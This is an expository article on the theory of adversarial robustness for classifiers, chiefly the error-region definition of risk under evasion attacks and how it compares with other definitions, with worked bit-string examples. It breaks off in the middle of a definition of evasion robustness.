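# Error-region robustness to evasion attacks: adversarial risk, perturbation budget and black-box attackers

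## The error region and what it means to push an input into it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as messages into spam and ordinary mail. Machine learning builds classifiers from labelled examples, and a good one makes few mistakes on new, unaltered inputs. Many good classifiers still fail when someone deliberately makes a small change to an input. In an evasion attack, the attacker perturbs a test input to find a nearby one that the classifier gets wrong, without changing the trained classifier itself. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that training produces a worse classifier.

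*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) traces work on evasion back to 2004 and 2005. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in 2013 for an input that an attacker has successfully altered. They found pairs of images that a person could not tell apart but a neural network labelled differently. Researchers then developed competing attacks and defences, and also asked the more theoretical question of whether robust classifiers exist at all for a given task. The answer depends on what counts as a successful attack. Under the error-region definition, an attack succeeds only if the classifier is wrong about the altered input itself.

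### The classification problem and its ordinary risk

The formal setting comes from *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018). A classification problem has a set $X$ of possible inputs, a set $Y$ of labels and a probability distribution $D$ that generates the inputs. The concept function $c$ is the ground truth, which gives every input its correct label. The hypothesis $h$ is the trained classifier, whose labels may be wrong. The problem specifies the classes of functions that $c$ and $h$ belong to. It also includes a distance $d$ between inputs, which is needed to define a slight alteration.

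In learning theory, a learner usually has to handle a whole family of distributions. Diochnos and colleagues mostly work with one fixed $D$ because they want to prove limits on robustness, and a limit is stronger if it holds even when everyone knows the distribution in advance.

The ordinary risk of $h$ is the probability that it mislabels a random, unaltered input:

$$\mathrm{Risk}(h,c) = \Pr_{x \leftarrow D}[h(x) \neq c(x)].$$

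The arrow means that $D$ generates $x$. The inputs on which $h$ and $c$ disagree form the error region,

$$E(h,c) = \{x \in X : h(x) \neq c(x)\},$$

so the ordinary risk is just the probability that a random input falls in $E(h,c)$. The usual letter for this base error is $\mu$. The region itself does not depend on $D$. An input can belong to it even if $D$ almost never generates that input, and under this definition an attacker may aim for such inputs too.

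The natural distance between bit strings is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. For example, 0110 and 0011 are at Hamming distance 2 because they differ in the second and fourth positions. Hamming distance also works for any input made up of $n$ separate coordinates, whatever values they take. It counts how many coordinates the attacker has changed and ignores by how much. For inputs in Euclidean space, one can use straight-line distance instead without changing the definitions below.

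### Risk and robustness under attack

Suppose now that $D$ generates an input $x$ and that an attacker may replace it with any $x'$ within distance $r$. The number $r$ is the worst-case budget, since it caps the change to every single input. The error-region risk at $r$ is the probability that this budget is enough:

$$\mathrm{Risk}_r(h,c) = \Pr_{x \leftarrow D}[\text{some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le r \text{ has } h(x') \neq c(x')].$$

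In words, it is the chance that a random input has a point of the error region within distance $r$. Both sides of the inequality $h(x') \neq c(x')$ concern the altered input. The attacker has to find a place where the classifier and the truth come apart, and neither the original label nor the original prediction enters into it. (Other definitions compare $h(x')$ with one of those two instead.)

At $r = 0$ the attacker cannot move the input, so $x' = x$ and the formula reduces to the ordinary risk $\mu$. The error-region risk therefore includes the mistakes that $h$ makes without any attack, since an input already in the error region counts as a success without being moved. As $r$ grows, the risk rises or stays the same.

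*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) relies on a geometric description of the same risk. Expanding the error region by $r$ adds every point within distance $r$ of it, and the error-region risk at $r$ is the probability that $D$ assigns to this enlarged set. A classifier's vulnerability then depends on how fast the set grows with $r$, and $h$ and $c$ matter only through the shape and position of the region where they disagree.

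Risk fixes a budget and asks for a probability. One can also ask how far away the trouble is on average. The error-region robustness is the expected distance from a random input to the error region:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \leftarrow D}\big[\inf\{r : \text{some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le r \text{ has } h(x') \neq c(x')\}\big].$$

The infimum, written inf, is the smallest budget that suffices for the input $x$, or the limit of such budgets if no smallest one exists. An input inside the error region contributes zero. A low value means that a typical input is close to the error region.

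If $h$ and $c$ agree on every input, the error region is empty. The risk is then zero for every $r$, and Diochnos and colleagues set the robustness to infinity because no perturbation can produce a misclassified input.

### A three-bit example

Let the inputs be strings of three fair, independent bits, so that each of the eight strings has probability 1/8. Let the ground truth $c$ label every string 0. Let the classifier $h$ output the majority bit, which is 1 if the string has at least two ones and 0 otherwise. This classifier is too inaccurate to use in practice, but every quantity is easy to check by hand.

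The classifier is wrong exactly when it outputs 1, so the error region consists of the four strings with at least two ones (011, 101, 110 and 111). The base error is $\mu = 4/8 = 1/2$. The number of ones in a string determines its distance to the nearest mistake.

| Strings | Probability | $c$ | $h$ | Hamming distance to the error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 001, 010, 100 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
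| 011, 101, 110 | 3/8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With $r = 0$, only the four strings already in the error region count, so the risk is 1/2. With $r = 1$, the attacker can also push the three strings that contain a single one into the error region. For instance, flipping the middle bit of 001 gives 011, which the classifier labels 1 although the truth is still 0. These three strings add 3/8, so the risk is 7/8. The attacker cannot push 000 into the error region by flipping one bit, because every string at distance 1 from it has a single one, and the classifier correctly labels those strings 0. With $r = 2$, the attacker can turn 000 into 011, so the risk is 1.

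The robustness is the average of the distances in the table, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{3}{8}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{5}{8}.$$

Diochnos and colleagues prove that, for uniformly random bit strings, the same number can be computed from the risks alone. If $h$ and $c$ disagree somewhere, the robustness equals the sum of $1 - \mathrm{Risk}_r(h,c)$ over all integers $r \ge 0$. This holds because an input at distance $k$ from the error region is still safe at the $k$ budgets $0, 1, \dots, k-1$, so it contributes to exactly $k$ terms. In the example, the sum is $1/2 + 1/8 + 0 = 5/8$.

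The figure 5/8 is also the average number of bits changed by an attacker that always moves the input to the nearest point in the error region. The average budget of an attacker, written $b$, is the expected distance by which it moves an input, taken over the random inputs and any random choices the attacker makes. Here an average budget of 5/8 of a bit raises the risk to 1, although the attacker has to change two bits when the input is 000. An attacker limited to one bit per input can raise the risk to at most 7/8. Interpreting a statement about budgets therefore requires knowing whether the budget is an average or a strict cap. An average budget generally looks smaller because inputs that need few changes offset those that need more.

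### What the attacker can compute and what it can query

The formulas for risk and robustness depend only on whether a bad input exists within reach. They are information-theoretic, which in this literature means that they assume an attacker with unlimited computation and full knowledge of $h$, $c$ and $D$. Diochnos and colleagues point out that finding the bad input might be computationally infeasible even though it exists.

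Even when an input is close to the error region, an attacker may not know which bits to change to reach it. With three bits this hardly matters, since the attacker can try all eight strings. But there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to change exactly ten bits of a 1,000-bit string, and trying them all at a billion per second would take over eight million years.

To take this into account, theorists borrow a convention from cryptography and count an attacker as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that some fixed polynomial in the length of the input bounds the number of steps it takes. The attacker may make random choices. Exhaustive search within a fixed distance $r$ technically qualifies, because the number of strings to try grows roughly like $n^r$, where $n$ is the input length. If the budget $r$ grows with $n$, however, no polynomial bounds that number. A computational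 notion of robustness concerns what efficient attackers can achieve.

Safety against attackers with unlimited computation is the better guarantee for a defender because it also covers efficient attackers. An efficient attack, however, is the stronger result for someone trying to show that a classifier is vulnerable, since it provides a method for finding the bad input.

A black-box attacker can submit an input to the classifier and see the label it returns, but cannot inspect the classifier's internals, such as the weights of a neural network. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, let their black-box attacker query the hypothesis $h$, the ground truth $c$, and a sampler that returns a fresh random input from $D$. Their attacker sees only the label from the classifier, but they note that some other authors let a "black-box"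 attacker see the probability that the classifier assigns to each label.

Access to $c$ is the unusual item on that list. The attacker needs it because of how the error-region definition measures success. To check whether a candidate $x'$ lies in the error region, the attacker queries both functions at $x'$ and compares the answers. With $h$ alone, it could not tell a mistake from a correct prediction. In the three-bit example, a query to $h$ at 011 returns 1, and the attacker learns that this is a mistake only when a query to $c$ returns 0. For a task like image recognition, where human judgement serves as the ground truth, querying $c$ amounts to asking a person what the altered picture shows. Giving an attacker this access is a strong assumption, though a human attacker could often supply the answer without asking anyone.

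An attacker who can only query a classifier can sometimes learn it completely. Suppose that $h$ outputs 1 exactly when all the bits in some hidden set are 1. Diochnos and colleagues observe that $n$ queries are enough to reconstruct $h$. The attacker submits each string that has a single zero and ones everywhere else, and the output is 0 exactly when the zero falls on a bit in the set. No method this simple works for classifiers in general, so whether black-box access is a serious handicap depends on the problem.

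### Where the definition comes from

Diochnos and colleagues named and formalised the error-region definition, but they describe it as implicit in an earlier paper by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). That paper studies an artificial task in which every input lies on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to predict which. The length of the input vector unambiguously determines the correct answer.

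Gilmer and colleagues studied the probability of the set $E$ of misclassified points and the average distance from a random input to the nearest point of $E$. This average is the error-region robustness under straight-line distance. They also related the average distance to the probability that a random input lies within a given distance of $E$, which is essentially the error-region risk.

In one experiment they trained a neural network on the task in 500 dimensions and tested it on 20 million random points. It made no errors on these points, but a deliberate search found errors elsewhere. The nearest error the search found was on average 0.18 away from a random starting point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The search does not always find the nearest error, so the true average distance may be smaller. This is an error-region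 result because the search never left the sphere on which it started, so the correct label stayed the same and each error it found was a real mistake by the network.

Diochnos and colleagues then stated the definition for arbitrary classification problems and arbitrary distances. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) calls the same quantity the "exact in the ball" robust risk, where the ball is the set of points within the attacker's reach. That name has stayed in use in later work on how many training examples a robust learner needs, including *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) and the thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023). The exact-in-the-ball papers use $\rho$ for the radius $r$, while Mahloujifar and Mahmoody use it for the level of risk that the attacker wants to reach.

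## How the error-region test differs from other definitions of an adversarial example

The error-region test, $h(x') \neq c(x')$, compares the classifier's prediction on the altered input with that input's correct label. Many authors instead compare $h(x')$ with the classifier's original prediction, $h(x)$, or with the original correct label, $c(x)$. For small changes to photographs, these tests usually give the same result, so they are easy to treat as interchangeable. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that researchers often confuse them, which can produce claims that only seem to contradict each other.

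### Four tests for a successful attack

Diochnos and colleagues sort the definitions by what each one compares $h(x')$ with. Under the prediction-change test, $h(x') \neq h(x)$, an attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's prediction. This test doesn't use the ground truth, so anyone who can query the classifier can check whether an attack succeeded. Szegedy and colleagues used it in 2013.

Under the corrupted-instance test, $h(x') \neq c(x)$, the attacker succeeds if the classifier fails to give $x'$ the correct label of the original input $x$. The test treats $x'$ as a damaged copy of $x$, whose original label the classifier should still recover. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* calls the resulting risk "constant in the ball", because a classifier is safe at $x$ only if it outputs $c(x)$ at every point within the attacker's reach. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of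 Adversarial Risk*, confirm that the two names refer to the same family of risks.

Benchmarks for image classifiers normally use the corrupted-instance test. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the fraction of test images that the classifier labels correctly and keeps labelling the same way under every permitted change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise defines an adversarial example relative to an input and its accompanying label.

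In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) proposed a stricter test, in which the attacker must make the classifier mislabel the input without changing its true label, so that $c(x') = c(x)$ and $h(x') \neq c(x)$. In place of $c$ they use a "base classifier", which for pictures would be human vision. Their formal definition also requires $h(x) = c(x)$, because they count an input that was already misclassified as an ordinary error. Their adversarial risk therefore excludes the base error, whereas the error-region risk includes it.

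Diochnos and colleagues call this the strong definition, but they paraphrase it as requiring both $h(x') \neq c(x)$ and $h(x') \neq c(x')$. With two labels the paraphrase is accurate, because $h(x')$ can differ from both $c(x)$ and $c(x')$ only if those two labels are equal. With three or more labels it is looser than the original. If an attacker turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog and the classifier labels it a ship, the attack satisfies the paraphrase but not the original definition.

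Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1, and the classifier labels the unaltered input correctly, with $h(x) = c(x) = 0$. The pair $(h(x'), c(x'))$ can then take four values.

| $c(x')$ | $h(x')$ | Error-region | Prediction-change | Corrupted-instance | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | success | success | success | success |
| 1 | 0 | success | no | no | no |
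| 1 | 1 | no | success | success | no |

All four tests agree when the true label stays at 0, but they disagree when the attacker changes it. Let label 1 mean spam, and suppose someone rewrites a harmless message until it really is spam. If the filter still labels it as ordinary mail, the spam gets through, but the attack succeeds only under the error-region test. If the filter labels the rewritten message as spam, the label is correct, but the attack still succeeds under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance tests.

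The definitions also differ on inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. Under the error-region and corrupted-instance tests, these inputs count as successful attacks without any change, while Suggala and colleagues exclude them. Under the prediction-change test, the attacker still has to move such an input until the prediction changes. With two labels, the new prediction may well be the correct one, in which case correcting the error counts as a successful attack.

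### When the tests agree

Diochnos and colleagues name two assumptions that remove these differences. Truth proximity means that $c(x') = c(x)$ for every $x'$ that the attacker can reach from $x$. Initial correctness means that $h(x) = c(x)$ for the unaltered inputs drawn from $D$.

Truth proximity alone makes $c(x)$ and $c(x')$ the same label, so the error-region and corrupted-instance tests become identical. The strong test then differs from them only by excluding instances the classifier already got wrong. The prediction-change test needs both assumptions to agree with the others, because it uses $h(x)$ in place of the corrupted-instance test's $c(x)$. Diochnos and colleagues accept that both assumptions hold in some natural settings. For example, all the tests agree when people provide the ground truth, the original and altered images look alike to them, and the classifier was right about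 the original.

Even without truth proximity, the corrupted-instance and prediction-change risks stay close together. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, split the corrupted-instance successes into the inputs that the classifier already gets wrong and the inputs in its "margin area", which lie within distance $r$ of a point where its prediction changes. The probability of the margin area is just the prediction-change risk. If ER, PC and CI stand for error-region, prediction-change and corrupted-instance, it follows that

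$$\mathrm{Risk}^{PC}_r(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{Risk}^{CI}_r(h,c) \;\le\; \mathrm{Risk}^{PC}_r(h) + \mu.$$

An accurate classifier has a small $\mu$, so the two risks are then almost equal.

No such inequality connects either of them with the error-region risk. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* calls the error-region and corrupted-instance risks incomparable because either can be larger. Suppose, for example, that $D$ always generates the same string $x$, that flipping its first bit changes the true label, and that $h$ gives every string the label $c(x)$. The corrupted-instance risk is 0 for every budget because $h$ always outputs $c(x)$. The error-region risk is 1 once the attacker may flip one bit, because $h$ mislabels the flipped string.

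Truth proximity is also a much stronger assumption for bit strings than for photographs. Flipping one bit at a time can turn any string into any other, so if no single flip changed the true label, every string would have the same label. Truth proximity therefore fails somewhere for every non-constant $c$, even if the attacker has a budget of one bit. Initial correctness is just as demanding when the strings are uniformly random, because every string has positive probability and $h$ would have to equal $c$ everywhere. Diochnos and colleagues prove their general bounds for uniformly random strings, so they could not treat the definitions as interchangeable.

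### What happens to a perfect classifier

Now let $h = c$. Then the error-region risk is zero at every budget. An attacker cannot succeed under the strong test either, because $c(x')$ would have to both equal $c(x)$ and differ from it. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance tests both reduce to $c(x') \neq c(x)$, so the attacker succeeds whenever it can change the true label. Risk under these two tests measures how close typical inputs lie to a boundary between the true classes, which is a property of the task that no improvement to the classifier's accuracy can reduce.

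*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* illustrates this with parity functions. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in some chosen set are 1, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any bit in the set changes the output, so a classifier that has learned the function exactly still has a corrupted-instance risk of 1 against an attacker with a budget of one bit. Its corrupted-instance robustness is exactly one bit, while its error-region robustness is infinite. When the budget covers the whole space, a classifier can have zero corrupted-instance risk only if it is constant and the truth is constant on the inputs that $D$ generates. To have zero error-region risk at that budget, it must agree with the truth on every input.

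The same thing happens when inputs do not fully determine their labels. The classifier with the lowest possible ordinary error, called Bayes-optimal, then outputs the more probable label for each input. Pydi and Jog point out that it can still have positive corrupted-instance risk, and that zero risk is possible only if the two classes never overlap and lie at least $2r$ apart. If two inputs from different classes are closer than that, the attacker can move both to a point between them, where the classifier can be right about only one of the original labels. Pydi and Jog nevertheless use corrupted-instance risks throughout, and do not regard this behaviour as a defect. They see it as consistent with the literature on adversarial examples, in which evasion attacks force even a perfect classifier to make errors.

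Suggala and colleagues regard it as a defect that the older tests can make a classifier look fragile because it is accurate. In their example, two nearby points have opposite correct labels, so any classifier that labels both correctly has to change its prediction somewhere between them. The older tests count that change against the classifier. Several earlier papers had argued that accuracy and robustness trade off against each other, but Suggala and colleagues attribute the apparent trade-off to the definition of an adversarial example. They note that people seem to be both accurate and robust at recognising images.

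They support this with a theorem. Suppose the base classifier is Bayes-optimal and the learner, which may choose any measurable function, minimises the ordinary risk plus some fixed multiple of the strong adversarial risk. Every minimiser is then Bayes-optimal too, so there is no trade-off. If the condition $c(x') = c(x)$ is dropped from the definition, they can prove the same result only under the margin condition that almost no input lies within the attacker's reach of a point with a different Bayes-optimal label. This condition is truth proximity for almost every input, and without it a minimiser need not be Bayes-optimal. The theorem depends on measuring robustness against the best possible classifier. If the base classifier is inaccurate, the trade-off returns even under the strong test.

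Real data may satisfy the margin condition only approximately. Chowdhury and Urner measure how far a distribution departs from it by the margin rate, which is the probability that a random input lies within distance $r$ of a change in the Bayes-optimal label. If the margin rate at $r$ is at most some small number $\varepsilon$, then a classifier with the lowest corrupted-instance risk has ordinary risk within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and the Bayes-optimal classifier comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest corrupted-instance risk. But they also show that for some distributions with deterministic labels and well-separated classes, any larger $r$ makes the two optimal classifiers disagree on half of all inputs. So a benchmark that uses the corrupted-instance test with a slightly too large budget may give a good score to a classifier that is wrong much of the time.

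### Monotone conjunctions on uniform bits

A perfect classifier is an extreme case. Diochnos and colleagues study how far the tests diverge for imperfect classifiers, using a simple learning problem in which they can calculate nearly everything. The inputs are uniformly random strings of $n$ bits, and both the ground truth $c$ and the classifier $h$ are monotone conjunctions, meaning ANDs of unnegated variables. For example, $x_1 \wedge x_5 \wedge x_8$ outputs 1 if bits 1, 5 and 8 are all 1, and 0 otherwise.

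Let $m$ be the number of variables that $c$ and $h$ share, $u$ the number that appear only in $c$ (the learner has not discovered them) and $w$ the number that appear only in $h$ (the learner has wrongly included them). The sizes of the two conjunctions are $|c| = m + u$ and $|h| = m + w$. The base error is

$$\mu = \frac{2^w + 2^u - 2}{2^{m+u+w}}.$$

The numerator is the number of settings of these $m+u+w$ bits on which $h$ and $c$ disagree. The classifier outputs 1 and the truth is 0 when all the shared and wrongly included variables are 1 and at least one undiscovered variable is 0, which happens in $2^u - 1$ settings. The opposite mistake occurs when all the variables of $c$ are 1 and at least one wrongly included variable is 0, which adds $2^w - 1$ settings.

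For error-region robustness, Diochnos and colleagues prove that if $h \neq c$, then

$$\frac{\min(|h|,|c|)}{16} \;\le\; \mathrm{Rob}^{ER}(h,c) \;\le\; 1 + \min(|h|,|c|).$$

The upper bound comes from an explicit attack. The attacker sets every variable of the shorter conjunction to 1, which takes at most $\min(|h|,|c|)$ flips. If the longer conjunction also outputs 1, the attacker then flips one variable that appears only in the longer one, which makes the two disagree.

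Prediction-change robustness has an exact formula that does not involve $c$:

$$\mathrm{Rob}^{PC}(h) = \frac{|h|}{2} + 2^{-|h|}.$$

When $h$ outputs 0, the attacker has to flip every zero among the variables of $h$. On average half of these variables are zero, which gives the first term. The second term accounts for the strings on which $h$ outputs 1, which have no zeros among these variables but still need one flip.

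For corrupted-instance robustness they prove

$$\frac{|h|}{4} \;<\; \mathrm{Rob}^{CI}(h,c) \;<\; |h| + \frac{1}{2}.$$

Comparing the tests input by input gives a tighter upper bound. The attacker needs the same number of flips under the corrupted-instance and prediction-change tests if the classifier is right about $x$, and no flips under the corrupted-instance test if it is wrong. Corrupted-instance robustness is therefore at most $|h|/2 + 2^{-|h|}$.

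The error-region value depends on the shorter of the two conjunctions, while the other two values depend only on the length of $h$. They therefore differ greatly when a learner produces a long conjunction for a short target. For example, if $n = 100$, $c$ contains 20 variables and $h$ is the conjunction of all 100, then $m = 20$, $u = 0$ and $w = 80$, and the base error is $2^{-20} - 2^{-100}$, or about one in a million. By the usual standard $h$ is an excellent classifier, because it outputs 0 on every string except the all-ones string, and $c$ is also 0 on nearly every string.

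The error region consists of the strings in which the 20 variables of $c$ are all 1 and at least one of the other 80 bits is 0. On these strings the correct label is 1, but the classifier outputs 0. A random string has on average ten zeros among the 20 variables, and its other 80 bits almost certainly include a zero, so the attacker needs about ten flips on average.

Under the prediction-change test, the attacker has to make $h$ output 1, which takes about 50 flips because only the all-ones string does that. The corrupted-instance test requires the same string, since the true label of nearly every random input is 0, so the attacker again needs $h$ to output 1.

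| Test | Average number of flips needed | Risk if the attacker may flip 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Error-region | about 10 | about 0.59 |
| Prediction-change | about 50 | about $10^{-17}$ |
| Corrupted-instance | about 50 | about $10^{-6}$ |

A designer who relied on the corrupted-instance test would conclude that ten flips leave the classifier almost as reliable as before, but an attacker can use ten flips to make it wrong on more than half of all inputs. The test also counts the 50-flip attack as a success. This is strange because the attacker has changed half the input to reach the all-ones string, which is the only string that the classifier correctly labels 1.

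The strong test makes the same classifier look even safer. For an input whose true label is 0, the attacker would need a string with true label 0 that the classifier labels 1, and no such string exists. The strong risk therefore comes only from inputs whose true label is 1, so it is at most $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million, however many bits the attacker may flip. It is smaller still if one leaves out initial errors, as Suggala and colleagues do. They argue against the older tests that a classifier should not be penalised for changing its answer when the true label changes. That is a good reason to reject the attack on the all-ones string, but it gives much less reason to excuse this classifier for keeping its old answer after the true label has changed.

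### What two learning algorithms produce

Diochnos and colleagues also ran experiments to see which conjunctions real algorithms output and how robust those conjunctions are. They used strings of 100 bits and 30 target sizes: every size from 1 to 25, plus 30, 50, 75, 99 and 100. They ran each algorithm 500 times per size, each time with a new random target and new training examples. They estimated the robustness of each learned conjunction by attacking 10,000 fresh random strings.

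The first algorithm, FIND-S, starts with the conjunction of all 100 variables. For each training example with label 1, it removes the variables that are 0 in that example, because they cannot belong to the target. It ignores examples with label 0. Each run used 7,232 training examples, which by a standard formula is enough for the learned conjunction to have an ordinary error of at most 0.01 with probability at least 0.95.

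For targets of up to eight variables, FIND-S always found the exact target, so the error-region robustness was infinite. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance values remained finite, as they do for any perfect classifier. For targets of 20 or more variables, FIND-S almost always returned its initial full conjunction. A random string satisfies a 20-variable target with probability $2^{-20}$, so 7,232 examples contain on average 0.007 positive ones, and without a positive example the algorithm never removes anything. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness were both about 50 bits, and their curves were hard to tell apart. The error-region robustness was about half the size of the target, which is about ten bits for a 20-variable target and 25 bits for a 50-variable one. The gap between it and the other two measures closes as the target approaches 100 variables.

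This agrees closely with the worked example. The gap is largest when FIND-S has received no positive example and returns its initial guess. The average error for targets of 14 to 99 variables was still below one in ten thousand, so a test on unaltered inputs would not reveal a problem.

The second algorithm gave a much smaller gap. The Swapping Algorithm comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's work on evolvability, which models evolution as a form of learning. It keeps a current conjunction, generates neighbours by adding, removing or swapping a variable, and uses random examples to estimate how well each neighbour performs. If some neighbours are clearly better, it moves to one of them. Otherwise, it picks one that performs about as well. At the accuracy used in the experiments, it searches only conjunctions of at most eight variables. It identifies targets of up to eight variables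 exactly and returns an eight-variable approximation to larger ones.

Since $h$ is then never longer than $c$, the length of $h$ determines all three kinds of robustness. For targets of 20 or more variables, the three values nearly coincided, and the formula above gives about four bits for each. The prediction-change value was consistently a little higher, because under that test the attacker still has to alter inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. For targets of 9 to 19 variables, the error-region value differed slightly from the other two.

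The experiments therefore show that the size of the older tests' error depends on the learning algorithm, and that ordinary accuracy does not reveal it. They do not show that a fivefold overstatement of robustness is typical. Monotone conjunctions are also far from the problems that people worry about in practice. When Diochnos and colleagues submitted their paper to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, one reviewer asked for a learning setting in which the robustness of such conjunctions matters, and was not satisfied with their response.

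### Objections to the error-region test

Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the error-region test differs from earlier ones only where a small change to an input can change its correct class. Research on adversarial examples usually concerns changes that preserve the class, and the definitions coincide for those changes. This is a fair description of most work on images. If an attacker can alter each pixel only imperceptibly, switching from the corrupted-instance test to the error-region test will rarely change the result.

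But a general theorem about robustness has to cover budgets and distributions for which truth proximity fails, and on uniform bits it fails for every non-constant ground truth. Truth proximity does not always hold for images either. Suggala and colleagues reproduce examples from earlier work in which a small perturbation changes what the picture shows, in some cases by altering only 4.5% of the pixels.

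Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, give a more recent example from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They alter a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with the same maximum change to any pixel value. Noise, blur and stronger colours leave it recognisable as a rose hip, but the fourth alteration turns it into a picture of a different class. A classifier that is robust, in the corrupted-instance sense, to all changes of that size must label the fourth picture a rose hip too. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that perfect robust accuracy under such a budget may be neither achievable nor desirable. The maximum change in their example is 240 on a scale of 255, which is easily visible, so the example shows a problem with large budgets but does not refute the reviewer's point about small ones.

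Muthukumar and colleagues want to measure perturbation size so that changes towards another class count as larger than changes such as blur. Their definition of an adversarial perturbation resembles the strong test. The true label must stay the same and the classifier must misclassify the altered input, but it need not have classified the original correctly. They distinguish this definition from robust accuracy, which they say measures stability rather than correctness because it compares $h(x')$ with the original label.

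The reviewer who raised the point about small changes also asked what happens when labels are partly random. Suppose that identical inputs sometimes have different labels. Even a Bayes-optimal classifier then makes some mistakes on ordinary data. But if that classifier is taken as the ground truth, its error region is empty and its error-region risk is zero. Its risk under attack would then be lower than its ordinary risk, which is absurd. Diochnos and colleagues avoid this paradox because they also measure ordinary risk against $c$, so both risks would be zero. But this works only because their framework assumes that every input has exactly one correct label. The corrupted-instance test doesn't need that assumption, because it compares the prediction with the label that came with the original input. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* counts this as an advantage. For tasks with noisy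 labels, the error-region test needs a further convention about which label is correct.

An input can have a correct label that nobody knows. A dataset normally includes $c(x)$ for its own inputs, but not $c(x')$ for the altered versions an attacker might create. Liu therefore considers the error-region definition inconvenient, includes it only for completeness, and works with corrupted-instance accuracy and prediction-change robustness instead. Diochnos and colleagues reply that the definition of a quantity should be kept separate from the methods for estimating it. The older tests may be useful approximations when the correct label of $x'$ is unavailable, but this does not make them the right definition of an error.

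People can sometimes supply the missing labels. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* gives the example of internet users captioning images. A researcher could run an ordinary corrupted-instance attack and ask people to label only the altered images on which it succeeded. This would weed out the cases in which the true label and the prediction had changed together. It would not find cases in which the true label had changed and the prediction had not, such as the ten-flip attack on the full conjunction, because a corrupted-instance attack does not search for them.

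For some altered inputs, $c(x')$ may not exist. An attacker can alter a photograph until it shows nothing in particular, and a person asked to label it might reasonably answer "I do not know". The formal definition assumes that $c$ labels every input in $X$, so it does not cover such a picture unless one adds a third label for it. Muthukumar and colleagues handle this by requiring the altered input to stay within the set of inputs for which the task makes sense. This keeps the definition consistent, but a real attacker need not respect the restriction, and a deployed classifier will still output some label for a meaningless picture.

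The practical advantage of the corrupted-instance test is that it needs only a labelled dataset and access to the classifier. This has made standardised comparisons possible, such as RobustBench, a public leaderboard cited by Muthukumar and colleagues that ranks classifiers by robust accuracy under a fixed budget. The measurements are not exact, because nobody can try every possible change to an image. Researchers instead run a collection of strong attacks and count an image as safe if all of them fail. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* points out that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed. For real-valued inputs in general, *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* finds it unclear how to evaluate either the corrupted-instance or the error-region risk exactly, even with unlimited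 queries to the ground truth.

Chowdhury and Urner try to keep the convenience of labelled data without requiring the classifier's prediction to stay constant where the true label changes, so they let the perturbation budget vary from point to point. Under their adaptive test, a classifier fails at $x$ if it mislabels $x$, or if its prediction changes somewhere inside the largest ball around $x$ on which the Bayes-optimal label is constant. A Bayes-optimal classifier used as the reference therefore fails only at points it mislabels.

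The adaptive test estimates the size of the ball from the data, since the Bayes-optimal classifier is normally unknown. For each labelled example, it finds the nearest example with a different label and requires a constant prediction within some fraction of that distance. If the fraction is at most one half, balls around examples with different labels cannot overlap, so the requirements never conflict. When labels are deterministic, adding artificial examples from these balls to the training data provably does not stop a simple nearest-neighbour classifier from approaching zero error as the dataset grows. The test still assumes that the true label is constant inside each ball, which a finite dataset cannot guarantee. If the label changes in a part of the ball that contains no training examples, the test will penalise a classifier that predicts the change correctly.

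## The base-error threshold and robustness from one risk level to another

Under the error-region test, no attack can succeed against a classifier that is correct on every input. A general claim that classifiers for some task are vulnerable must therefore exclude perfect ones. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody do this with a threshold on the base error. They measure the perturbation budget an attacker needs to raise the risk from a starting level $\mu$ to a target level $\rho$, and define it both for attackers with unlimited computation and for those that run in polynomial time.

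### The definition clause by clause

Take a classification problem with an input distribution $D$, a distance $d$, a class $\mathcal{C}$ of possible ground truths and a class $\mathcal{H}$ of possible classifiers. Let $0 < \mu < \rho \le 1$. The $\mu$-to-$\rho$ evasion robustness of the problem is at most $b$ if there is an attacker $A$ such that every $h \in \mathcal{H}$ and $c \in \mathcal{C}$ with $\Pr_{x \leftarrow D}[x \in E(h,c)] \ge \mu$ satisfy both

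$$\Pr_{x \leftarrow D}\big[A^{h,c,D}(x) \in E(h,c)\big] \ge \rho \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x \leftarrow D}\big[d(x, A^{h,c,D}(x))\big] \le b.$$

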